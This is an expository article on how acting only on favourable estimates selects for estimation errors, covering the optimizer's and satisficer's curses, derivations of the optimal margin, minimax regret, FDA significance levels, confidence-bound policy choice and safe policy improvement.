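# Action thresholds and friction as protection against acting on estimation errors

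## How acting on an apparent edge selects errors

An action threshold is a rule for acting only when the estimated advantage reaches a set level. Companies apply such rules to investments and bettors to wagers, and engineers build them into software that may decline to answer. Fees, paperwork and other friction have a similar effect, since they make small advantages not worth pursuing. One justification for both is that they can screen out some mistaken actions caused by estimation errors. Anyone who acts only when an estimate looks favourable will disproportionately act on estimates that are too high. Results then fall short of the estimates on average, even if the people who made the estimates were unbiased.

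### A manager with 400 proposals

Suppose a factory manager receives 400 proposals for small improvements over several years. An analyst gives her an **estimate** of each project's value to the firm, in thousands of dollars. The manager accepts every project whose estimate is positive. In truth, 100 of the projects are worth 10 each and the other 300 lose 10 each. The **error** is the estimate minus the true value. In each group, the analyst gets half the projects exactly right, estimates a quarter 20 too high and estimates a quarter 20 too low. The errors average zero in each group, so the estimates are unbiased.

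| Estimate | Good projects | Bad projects | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 75 | −2 |
| −10 | 25 | 150 | about −7 |
| −30 | 0 | 75 | −10 |

The manager accepts the 150 projects in the top two rows. Their estimates add up to 2,000, or two million dollars, but their true values add up to zero, because 75 of the projects gain 10 and the other 75 lose 10. The analyst's errors average zero over all 400 proposals but more than 13 over the 150 accepted ones.

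The **break-even point** is the true value at which acting and not acting are equally good, which is zero here. The **edge** is the amount by which a project's value exceeds the break-even point. A losing project with an estimate of 10 has an apparent edge of 10 and a true edge of −10. The **threshold** is the lowest estimate at which the manager acts, and the **margin** is the threshold minus the break-even point. Her threshold equals the break-even point, so her margin is zero. If she required an estimate of at least 20, her margin would be 20.

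**Friction** is anything that makes acting or changing position costly, and it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Suppose each installation stops a production line, at a cost of 4 that the analyst left out. This real cost raises the break-even point to 4. Now suppose instead that the finance department deducts 20 from every estimate as a precaution. The firm spends nothing extra, so the break-even point stays at zero, but a project now needs an original estimate above 20 to be approved. The deduction therefore creates a margin above break-even. **Abstention** means declining to act and taking a known default outcome, as when the manager turns a project down and keeps the firm's money.

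### Picking the highest of several estimates

In the best-known version of the problem, there is no threshold, and a manager who can afford one project picks the one with the highest estimate. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named this case in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The **optimizer's curse** is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. They define an option's true value as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time and money would produce. An estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when the full analysis would cost millions. They call the realised value minus the estimate the *postdecision surprise* (a disappointment if negative), a term they take from a 1984 article by Harrison and March in *Administrative Science Quarterly*.

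The proof takes two steps, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out compactly. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because b's true value is at least as high as c's. The second holds because c has the highest estimate. The true values alone determine which option is b, so the error in its estimate averages zero over all the estimates that the analyst might have produced. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average, and the average of the left-hand side, the expected disappointment, cannot be negative. It equals zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. The argument requires only that the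 estimates be unbiased. The errors may have a distribution of any shape, differ in size from option to option, and depend on one another.

The size of the disappointment does depend on such details. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, the options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. The expected disappointment is then 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It grows more slowly after that. A textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which the blogger lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts the figure for 30 options at around two. Because the disappointment is proportional to the spread of the errors, an analyst whose errors have twice the spread causes twice the disappointment.

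Identical true values are the worst case, because the ranking then reflects nothing except error. Smith and Winkler also spaced three options evenly, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again in standard deviations of the error. The disappointment figures that they first printed for this case were too low, owing to a fault in their simulation. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their own paper, replaced them:

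| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters because lecture notes and other copies still contain the old numbers. At a gap of one standard deviation, the paper's figure was 0.22, less than half the correct value. A decision maker who picks the best option nearly three times in four should still expect the outcome to fall short of the estimate by about half a standard deviation.

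The disappointment is also smaller when errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal true value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an option with a high estimate. The chosen estimate is too low the other 25% of the time, so on average it overstates the value by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. Real options often share errors. For example, rival plans for developing one oil field may all use the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground.

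In the oil example, an error shared by all the drilling plans cancels when the company compares one plan with another, but not when it compares drilling with staying out, because staying out involves no estimate of the oil. If the company drills only when the plans look profitable, it will drill too often in fields where the shared estimate is too high.

### Accepting whatever clears a line

The factory manager makes that second comparison 400 times. Her projects do not compete with each other, and each needs only a positive estimate. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) names this case and defines it as a systematic overvaluation of any uncertain prospect chosen because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks calls it the most general of a family that includes the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in auctions, which needs rival bidders. The curses overlap, since Smith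 and Winkler's proof also covers this case. Accepting or rejecting one project is equivalent to choosing between the project and an alternative known to be worth exactly the threshold.

The average error among accepted projects is positive, which is easiest to see by grouping projects by their true value. The manager accepts a project that truly loses 10 only if its error is above 10, so all the accepted projects in this group have large positive errors. She accepts a project truly worth 10 unless its error is −10 or lower, so she rejects only those with the most pessimistic estimates. In both groups, the errors averaged zero before she excluded the lowest ones, so the remaining errors must average more than zero. She rejects the largest share of projects in the groups with the lowest true values, so their average error rises the most. She would accept a project far above the threshold with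 almost any error, so its estimate stays close to unbiased even after selection.

A single threshold can select for errors about as strongly as a choice among several options. If a project's true value lies exactly at the threshold and the error in its estimate is normally distributed, the manager accepts it half the time, and the accepted estimates are too high by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the average error from choosing the highest estimate among three identical options.

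Rejection also selects errors, but in the opposite direction. In the factory, the errors in the 250 rejected proposals average −8, and 25 of those proposals would have made money. The manager never finds this out, because nobody builds a rejected project. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) describes the effect as regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. A project may score well because it is good or because the error was favourable, and a high score makes both more likely. If a second analyst with independent errors remeasured the manager's 150 accepted projects, their average score would drop from about 13 to about zero.

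The result holds on average across accepted projects, but not for every one. Rasmusen shows that, when true values and errors both follow symmetric distributions with a single peak, a project's expected true value lies between its estimate and the average of the pool it came from. An estimate above the pool average is therefore probably too high, and one below it is probably too low. In a firm whose typical proposal is worth 30, a project with an estimate of 5 is probably better than it looks. The firm's accepted projects are still overestimated on average, because the overstatement in the high estimates outweighs the understatement in the low ones.

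Writers on corporate finance made the accept-or-reject argument long before it had a name. In 1974, K. C. Brown published a note in the *Journal of Finance* on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital projects. Rasmusen credits Brown and Smidt (1979) with observing that estimates for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms reject projects with low estimates.

The pattern Brown set out to explain is well documented. Linder (2005) reviewed 35 studies of forecasting accuracy, published between 1954 and 2002, and concluded that over-optimism appears to be a real problem in forecasts for capital projects. In a 1987 survey of large American companies that Rasmusen cites, 80% of finance officers thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high; 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. They may be right, but the outcomes of accepted projects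 cannot confirm it, because honest forecasts followed by selection produce the same shortfall as inflated forecasts. In most firms both are probably present. Projects that a company had to carry out whatever the estimate, such as those required by law, would give a cleaner test, since any average shortfall there could not come from selection.

### An overstated value and a wrong choice

Whether the estimate overstates the value of the chosen option and whether the decision maker should have chosen differently are separate questions, and they often have different answers.

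In a February 2026 essay, *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator who ranks 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors one of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top-ranked programme was typically about 50 lives too high, roughly a 25% overstatement. That programme was still the best one in slightly more than half of the runs. When the programmes come from the same pool and their estimates are equally noisy, the one with the highest estimate is the best available choice, so the evaluator should still fund it but expect it to save fewer lives than estimated.

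titotal then made the errors of 15 programmes four times as large, without making those programmes any better or worse on average. The highest estimate now belonged to one of these speculative programmes 93% of the time. In most runs that was the wrong pick, and an evaluator who ignored the speculative group altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Here the noise had changed the ranking itself. *Shrinkage*, which means moving an estimate toward a prior or group average, and further the noisier it is, would leave the order unchanged in the first simulation and often reverse it in the second. The size of the effect depends on titotal's assumption that both groups are equally good underneath; a speculative group with a wider spread of true effects would deserve more of its high rankings.

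A method can also remove the overstatement without improving the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a decision maker who has two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, chooses by the first, and uses the second to estimate the chosen option's value. Expected disappointment falls to zero because the errors in the second set of estimates did not affect the selection. But the choice uses only half of the evidence, so it may well be worse than one based on both estimates.

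When the alternative is to do nothing, overstatement and wrong choices are harder to separate. The manager always compares a project's uncertain estimated value with the known value of the default, which is the most extreme form of the unequal case. Rasmusen similarly argues that if the profitability of a company's existing way of working were as uncertain as that of new proposals, there would be no reason to hold the proposals to a higher standard.

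The factory's 125 projects with an estimate of 10 are worth −2 on average, so accepting them as a group is a mistake. The 25 projects with an estimate of 30 are worth 10 each, so the manager is right to accept them all even though their estimates are three times too high. With a threshold of 20, she would reject the first group and keep the second, raising the true total from 0 to 250. She would also give up 50 good projects that she cannot distinguish from the 75 bad ones by their estimates, and the projects she accepted would still fall short of their estimates by 20 each.

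## When a required margin helps, and how large it should be

The factory manager's margin of 20 helped because the average proposal lost 5, and a small positive estimate from a noisy analysis was too weak as evidence to outweigh that average loss. If the average proposal had made money, the same margin could have cost the firm a great deal. The right margin depends on how far the average option is from break-even, how much the options' true values vary, and how noisy the estimates are.

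### Deriving the margin

Suppose the true values in a pool of options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance T. Each estimate x is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance S. The break-even point is c. Before any analysis, the best guess about an option's value is m. Afterwards it is the *posterior mean*, a weighted average of the estimate and the pool mean:

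posterior mean = (T·x + S·m) / (T + S).

The weight on the estimate, T/(T + S), is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. A decision maker who wants the highest expected total should act whenever the posterior mean exceeds c. Multiplying both sides by T + S and rearranging gives

x > c + (c − m)·S/T.

The right-hand side is the best threshold, so the best margin is (c − m)·S/T. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) derive the same result differently in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, for a company deciding whether to launch a website change. They set the break-even point at zero, write the expected loss as a function of the threshold, and prove that only −m·S/T minimises it.

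The sign of the margin depends only on m and c. The margin is positive if the average option is worse than break-even and negative if it is better. A negative margin means the decision maker should accept some options whose estimates fall short of break-even. If the average option just breaks even, the margin is zero however noisy the estimates are. Otherwise, noise affects the size of the margin, so estimates of unequal reliability call for different thresholds.

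The formula assumes normal distributions, and heavy-tailed errors can change even the shape of the best rule. The formula is still a useful guide in the factory, where nothing is normally distributed. The projects there have a mean of −5 and a variance of 75, and the analyst's errors have a variance of 200, so the margin is 5 × 200/75, or about 13. No project has an estimate between 10 and 30, so a threshold of 13 selects the same 25 projects as a threshold of 20.

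Each extra dollar of real cost raises the threshold by more than a dollar (1 + S/T dollars), because c appears twice in the threshold. *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) gives the example of an innovation that costs $10,000. Before the company tests it, the expected benefit is zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If the test has a standard error of $10,000, the company should adopt the innovation when the estimated benefit exceeds $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, the threshold rises to $20,000. If the company instead waited for statistical significance, commonly an estimate two standard errors above zero, it would need an estimated benefit of $20,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

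### A worked example

In this example, the average option loses 0.5, so m = −0.5, with T = 1, S = 4 and c = 0. The errors then have a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the true values. The best margin is 0.5 × 4/1 = 2. The table shows the results for five thresholds. The last column is the average gain per opportunity, counting rejected options as zero.

| Threshold | Share accepted | Average estimate of accepted options | Their average true value | Gap | Gain per opportunity |
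|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 1.61 | −0.08 | 1.69 | −0.032 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.34 | 0.07 | 2.27 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 13% | 3.12 | 0.22 | 2.90 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 6% | 3.96 | 0.39 | 3.57 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.83 | 0.57 | 4.27 | 0.013 |

Someone who acts on every positive estimate loses 0.032 per opportunity and would do better never to act. Requiring a margin of 2 turns that loss into a gain of 0.030. This is only about 15% of the 0.198 that a person who knew every true value could gain, because a margin doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Setting the margin one unit below the best value reduces the gain by about 0.013, and setting it one unit above reduces the gain by about 0.007.

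Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 improves decisions, but the reported estimates of accepted options then exaggerate their true value by an average of 2.9, up from 1.7. Errors account for 80% of the variance of the estimates here, so on average 80% of any estimate's excess over the pool mean is error. The higher threshold raises the average accepted estimate by 1.51, of which 0.30 is real value and 1.21 is additional error. The 0.30 is enough to turn a losing set of options into a profitable one.

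An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes could easily misread the margin's effect, because accepted projects fall further short of their forecasts after the firm introduces it, even though the firm now makes money. The total shortfall declines from 0.70 to 0.38 per opportunity because the firm accepts fewer than a third as many projects.

The same margin does harm in a better pool. If the average option gains 0.5 and nothing else changes, the best threshold is −2, which yields 0.530 per opportunity. A threshold of zero yields 0.468, and a margin of 2 yields only 0.268. Accepting every option, which requires no analysis, yields 0.500, so the margin that helped the first decision maker leaves the second with little more than half of that.

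In a pool that breaks even on average, accepting every positive estimate earns 0.178 per opportunity, and no other threshold does better, even though the accepted estimates are too high by 1.43 on average. A large, predictable overstatement is therefore not by itself evidence that the decision maker needs a margin.

### Shrinkage and the margin are the same correction

The posterior mean is a shrunken estimate. In the worked example, it equals 0.2x − 0.4, which is positive exactly when the raw estimate x exceeds 2. A decision maker can therefore select the same options either by shrinking every estimate and accepting the positive ones, or by accepting the options with raw estimates above 2.

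Raw and shrunken estimates give different values for the accepted options. The options accepted with a margin of 2 have an average raw estimate of 3.12 and an average shrunken estimate of 0.22, which is also their average true value. Ben-Haim, summarising Smith and Winkler, notes that choosing by posterior means removes the optimizer's curse. A firm that prefers to decide with raw estimates and a margin should still use the shrunken estimates in its budget.

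Shrinking the estimates and requiring a margin make the same correction, so using both corrects for the error twice. Suppose the factory's analyst shrinks her estimates and reports the projects with a raw estimate of 30 at their average true value of 10. The other groups now have negative estimates, so a threshold of zero would select the right projects. But if the finance department still deducts 20 from every estimate, the firm approves nothing and forgoes the gain of 250. In the normal example, someone who shrinks the estimates and then requires a shrunken value of at least 2 needs a raw estimate of at least 12, which occurs about once in 88 million opportunities.

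Milder forms of the mistake are harder to notice. A decision maker who shrinks the estimates and then adds a small safety margin of 0.4 is in effect applying a threshold of 4 to the raw estimates, and loses more than half of the available gain. This can easily happen when one department prepares the estimates and another sets the threshold, since each may correct for optimism without knowing that the other has. Before adding a margin, the person setting the threshold needs to know whether the estimates are raw or have already been adjusted for error.

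Adding a margin to shrunken estimates requires a separate reason. For example, the analyst may have shrunk toward an average that is itself too optimistic, or left out a real cost. Ben-Haim notes that posterior means require probability distributions, and asks where these come from in practice. Setting the margin directly requires the same information, because the formula includes m, T and S.

### The case for no margin

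Some economists and statisticians would drop the margin when there is no reliable information about m and T. Their usual criterion is *minimax regret*. Regret is the difference between the result of the best decision and the result of the decision made. Accepting an option that loses 3 causes a regret of 3, and so does rejecting one that would have gained 3. For any true value, a rule's expected regret is the regret from a wrong decision times the probability of making it. The minimax-regret rule has the lowest maximum expected regret over all possible true values.

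With normally distributed errors, that rule is to act whenever the estimate exceeds the break-even point by any amount. The econometrician Charles Manski calls this the *empirical success rule*, and he, Jörg Stoye and others derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), Herbert Simon had already argued in 1945 that someone who must choose between two options at a given time should take the one the evidence favours, even if only slightly.

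Mistakes are common for options near break-even, but they cause little loss there. They cause larger losses for very good or very bad options, but are rare. Under the empirical success rule, expected regret is highest when an option's true value is about 0.75 standard deviations of the estimation error above or below break-even. The chance of a mistake there is 23%, and the expected regret is 0.17 standard deviations. Adding a margin lowers the highest regret from accepting bad options but raises the highest regret from rejecting good ones. With a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, which corresponds to a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, the highest regret falls to 0.008 standard deviations for accepting bad options and rises to 0.84 for rejecting good ones.

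To show that no other rule does better, *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) uses an imaginary pool in which half the options lie a fixed distance above break-even and half lie the same distance below. Because the pool is symmetric, the best rule is to act only when the estimate is above break-even. If the distance is 0.75 standard deviations, this rule has an expected regret of 0.17, so no rule can guarantee a lower expected regret.

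The average option in that imaginary pool breaks even, and the margin formula also gives zero for such a pool. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in what they assume about the average option. Records showing that the average proposal loses money are a basis for requiring a margin, but someone who knows nothing about the average has no basis for one in either direction. The empirical success rule limits regret in the worst case but does not guarantee a profit in a poor pool, and in the worked example it loses 0.032 per opportunity.

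Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, recommend each approach where its assumptions fit. A company with many past product tests can use them to estimate the distribution of true effects and then use posterior means. A new programme without such records can launch every change with a positive estimate, a rule they prove remains minimax optimal for a whole set of tests, even if the tests differ in precision.

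The result also depends on how regret enters the criterion. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) averages squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The empirical success rule is then no longer optimal, because its regret varies too much. The best policy is to be cautious by giving the new treatment to only a fraction of the population, without requiring a minimum estimate. The fraction approaches one as the estimate rises.

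A margin reappears under minimax regret when the decision maker can postpone the choice. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) add the option of paying for a follow-up study before deciding. The best rule is then to adopt a policy if the estimate is high enough, keep the status quo if it is low enough, and run the study if it lies in between. This middle range widens as the study gets cheaper. If the study is too expensive, the range disappears and the empirical success rule is again the best rule.

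Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied their rule to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and follow-up studies as precise as the originals. At $500,000 per study, another experiment was justified for only three programmes. The median break-even cost of a study was about $3,500 but the mean was $310,000, so the value of waiting was concentrated in a few programmes. When an estimate falls short of this kind of margin, there is reason to collect more evidence, whereas the factory manager rejects for good a project that falls short of hers.

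### Unequal losses and drug approval

A decision maker may also want a margin because a loss from acting seems worse than an equal gain forgone. Tetenov reports how much more such losses must count to justify the usual significance tests under minimax regret. If losses from wrongly accepting an option count three times as much as losses from wrongly rejecting one, the best rule is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 34% level, or a margin of about 0.4 standard errors. Justifying a 5% test requires a weight of 102 instead of three, and a 1% test requires 970. The weight has to make the two regrets given above for a 5% test, 0.84 and 0.008, equal, so 102 is their ratio.

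Using past data changes how heavily a company must weight losses to justify the conventional margin, but the weight is still large. For one Netflix programme, Sudijono and colleagues found that a 5% rule would suit a company that weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Ordinary caution can justify a margin, but hardly one that large.

Manski (2026) objects in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that conventional tests don't account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake. Researchers usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, but those numbers have no basis in statistical theory. Manski would start from the consequences for patients. For example, a treatment might make an illness milder without preventing it. If treatment lowers a healthy patient's welfare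 by 1 unit and raises an ill patient's by 9, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds 10%. This threshold already includes the harm of overtreatment, so demanding a higher probability because of that harm would count it twice.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. By convention, a trial succeeds at a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov and colleagues calculated the levels that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and lacks good treatments, the best level was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and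 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method for 25 diseases. In the model, each drug is equally likely to have one specified benefit or to have no benefit and harmful side effects. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines deaths and disability. The harm from approving an ineffective drug is 0.07 on the same scale for every disease. The calculation also includes harm to patients during the trial and harm from delaying an effective drug, and it selects the trial size and significance level together.

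The last column of the table converts their results into the smallest estimated benefit that would lead to approval, as a share of the benefit assumed for an effective drug.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per trial arm | Best significance level | Required estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 21% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 30% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 46% |
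| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 52% |
| Conventional trial with 90% power | – | 1,345 | 2.5% | 60% |

The 90% power in the last row means that an effective drug has a 90% chance of passing. The conventional trial requires a larger estimated effect than the recommended one, even for prostate cancer. The recommended significance level for prostate cancer is lower mostly because the recommended trial is larger and so has a smaller standard error. In a conventional trial with 1,345 patients per arm, the same costs would imply significance levels of about 18% for pancreatic cancer and 4% for prostate cancer. The case for accepting weaker evidence on deadly diseases still holds at that trial size, but the claim that the FDA is too lenient on prostate cancer depends on running much larger trials.

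The best level also depends on the assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only one pancreatic cancer drug in ten worked, the best level for the trial in the table would fall from 28% to about 9%. A low success rate lowers the level for the same reason that a pool of poor projects needs a larger margin, whereas severe disease raises it. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that results from earlier trials could supply better probabilities, and that the harm from side effects could vary from drug to drug.

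In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that allows such calculations but does not adopt any particular figures. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* covers trials that combine new data with prior information. The 2.5% level remains the default for conventional trials, but companies running Bayesian ones may propose success criteria that minimise expected loss. These criteria can reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments are available.

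The guidance also allows for a sceptical prior, which shrinks large apparent benefits, for instance when several closely related drugs have failed. For trials that may stop early, the FDA describes such a prior as an alternative to changing the decision rule. If a company had already shrunk its estimate because related drugs had failed, a stricter success criterion imposed for the same reason would correct for the same doubt twice.

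## Choosing the form of the rule when estimates differ in reliability

The best margin grows with the variance of the estimation error, so a firm that has careful studies of some projects and rough guesses about others needs more than one threshold. Many organisations use simpler rules that either ignore reliability or allow for it differently. The common forms are a fixed margin, a multiple of the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimation error), a margin proportional to the error variance, and a lower confidence bound.

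### Four rules and two options

In the pool from the earlier worked example, true values have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, and the break-even point is zero. Suppose half the estimates have an error standard deviation of 1 and the other half 2. Option A has an estimate of 1.2 from the reliable half, and option B has an estimate of 1.8 from the noisy half. Their posterior means are 0.35 and −0.04, so the decision maker should accept A and reject B, but a fixed margin of 1.5 would reject A and accept B.

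The last column of the table gives the average gain per opportunity over the whole pool.

| Rule | Threshold, reliable half | Threshold, noisy half | A | B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0 | accept | accept | 0.026 |
| Fixed margin of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | reject | accept | 0.046 |
| Best fixed margin | 0.88 | 0.88 | accept | accept | 0.053 |
| 1.64 standard errors | 1.64 | 3.29 | reject | reject | 0.038 |
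| Best multiple (0.75 standard errors) | 0.75 | 1.50 | accept | accept | 0.062 |
| Proportional to error variance | 0.5 | 2.0 | accept | reject | 0.065 |

A fixed margin deducts the same amount from every estimate, however noisy it is. This is the right correction when every estimate is exaggerated by the same amount. If every project's sponsor adds 1.5 to the estimate, deducting 1.5 corrects the estimates for both A and B. But noisy estimates clear a fixed margin more often than reliable ones. In this pool, a margin of 1.5 admits 8% of the options with reliable estimates and 19% of those with noisy ones, although the two halves of the pool are equally good.

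Setting the threshold at a multiple of the standard error requires no knowledge of the pool of options. With a multiple of 1.64, an option that is truly at or below break-even has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however noisy its estimate. However, this doesn't limit the share of accepted options that lose money, which here is about 12% in the reliable half and 31% in the noisy half.

A threshold of k standard errors also follows from minimax regret with unequal losses, a case Tetenov (2012) works out in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*. With this threshold, doubling the standard error doubles both the highest regret from accepting bad options and the highest regret from rejecting good ones. Their ratio depends only on k, so deciding how much more the first kind of regret counts also determines k.

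Using the conventional multiple can forgo much of the available return. In the table, it yields about 40% less than the best rule. In simulations based on Netflix's product tests, Sudijono and colleagues found that launching only changes with a p-value below 0.05 could forgo nearly 80% of the available returns, depending on the number of ideas and users.

A margin proportional to the error variance gives the highest expected total if the pool's mean and variance are correct. This margin is 0.5 standard errors for the reliable half and 1 for the noisy half, so no single multiple of the standard error is best for both. The best single multiple still captures 95% of the possible gain here, but it would lose more in a pool with a wider range of reliability.

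A product team that runs a larger test gets a smaller standard error and so faces a lower threshold. In the example, 13% of options pass when the error standard deviation is 2, 24% when it is 1, and 31% when there is no error. Sudijono and colleagues point out that teams may therefore want larger tests than the company should give them. At Netflix, the pass rate levels off quickly as tests grow, so this incentive is weak.

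The variance rule also assumes that options with noisy estimates are as good on average as the rest. *Compound Selection Decisions* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) warns that misjudging how quality relates to noise can harm the selection, and considers rules in which the pool's mean and variance may change with the standard error. If options with noisy estimates instead came from a pool that breaks even on average, B's posterior mean would be 0.36, slightly above A's. The pool could be this good if noisy estimates belong mainly to new kinds of project, where nobody has yet taken the easy gains.

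### Lower confidence bounds

A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors. For a single option with a known break-even point, accepting when the bound is above break-even is the same as requiring the estimate to exceed break-even by 1.64 standard errors. The two rules differ when someone must choose among several options, because the bound can also be used to rank them and reported as a cautious figure.

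Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, develop this use. Their rule chooses the policy with the highest value of

estimate − q × standard error.

The multiplier q comes from the distribution of the largest error among the policies on the menu, measured in standard errors. With 95% confidence, no policy's error exceeds q standard errors, so all the lower bounds hold at once, including the bound for the chosen policy, however the decision maker chose it. This protects the reported figure against the optimizer's curse without a separate correction. The confidence level is approximate because it relies on samples large enough for the estimates to be roughly normal.

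A longer menu requires a larger multiplier. With independent errors, q is 1.64 for one policy, 2.49 for eight and 3.20 for 75.

One application divides a budget among US social programmes, measuring each by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. Among six programmes for people aged 25 or under, the preschool programme Head Start has the highest estimate, 1.84, with a standard error of 0.47. Choosing by estimates alone would give Head Start the whole budget, with a lower bound of 0.51 on the benefit per dollar. The lower-bound rule gives Head Start 52% and a Wisconsin college grant 48%. This reduces the estimated benefit to 1.64 but raises the lower bound to 0.78, because independent errors partly cancel when the budget is split.

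The results for adult programmes appear to contain a mistake. Chernozhukov and colleagues report putting 68% of the money into Chicago housing vouchers, which return an estimated 0.65 per dollar, and 25% into health insurance for single adults in Oregon, which returns an estimated 1.16. They give the mixture's estimated return as 1.17, but the printed shares would return only about 0.79. Spending nearly everything on the Oregon programme, whose standard error is 0.04, would come close to both the reported return and the lower bound of 1.04. The comparison with the top-ranked adult programme is still useful, because that programme's estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of 1.11, which puts its lower bound at −2.06.

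To measure how much value is lost in exchange for the guarantee, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated four choices based on field experiments. They treated the original estimates as true values, added new errors, and compared the rule with choosing the highest estimate. The table shows the loss as a percentage of the best policy's value. The bad case is a loss exceeded only 5% of the time.

| Outcome to maximise | Average loss, highest estimate | Average loss, highest lower bound | Bad case, highest estimate | Bad case, highest lower bound |
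|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations, India | 7.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Vaccinations per dollar, India | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spending on preventive health, Kenya | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Days worked by rickshaw drivers, India | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

For measles vaccinations, the rule slightly increases the average loss but greatly reduces the loss in a bad case. In Kenya it does worse on both measures. Each policy there assigns one of five savings schemes to each of the four combinations of sex and marital status, which makes 625 possible policies, and those with the highest estimates also have large standard errors. In the original data, the rule chooses a policy with an estimate of 587 Kenyan shillings and a lower bound of 366 over one with an estimate of 890 and a lower bound of 100. The simulation may overstate the loss from this choice, because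 it treats 890 as the true value when part of that figure is probably luck.

A lower bound is therefore justified only if the decision-maker wants a guarantee or dislikes risk. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that a risk-averse person with normally distributed beliefs will maximise the estimate minus some multiple of its standard error. For a risk-neutral person, the multiple is zero. In their proof, the estimates and standard errors describe what the person believes after seeing the data, so they already include any shrinkage.

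### Leaving an existing policy only where the data suffice

A version of the same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Often the software must learn from a fixed set of records made under an older policy and can't try anything new before deployment. The usual method builds a model of the environment from the records and finds the best policy in that model. If an action appears only once or twice in the records and happened to turn out well, the new policy may rely heavily on it.

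*Safe policy improvement* aims for a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least about as well as the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum number of observations for each action in each situation. If an action has fewer, the algorithm defaults to giving it the same probability as under the old policy. It divides the remaining probability among the other actions according to the estimates.

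They prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the new policy's true performance falls short of the old one's by no more than a set allowance. The allowance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the minimum count, and it also shrinks as the estimated improvement grows.

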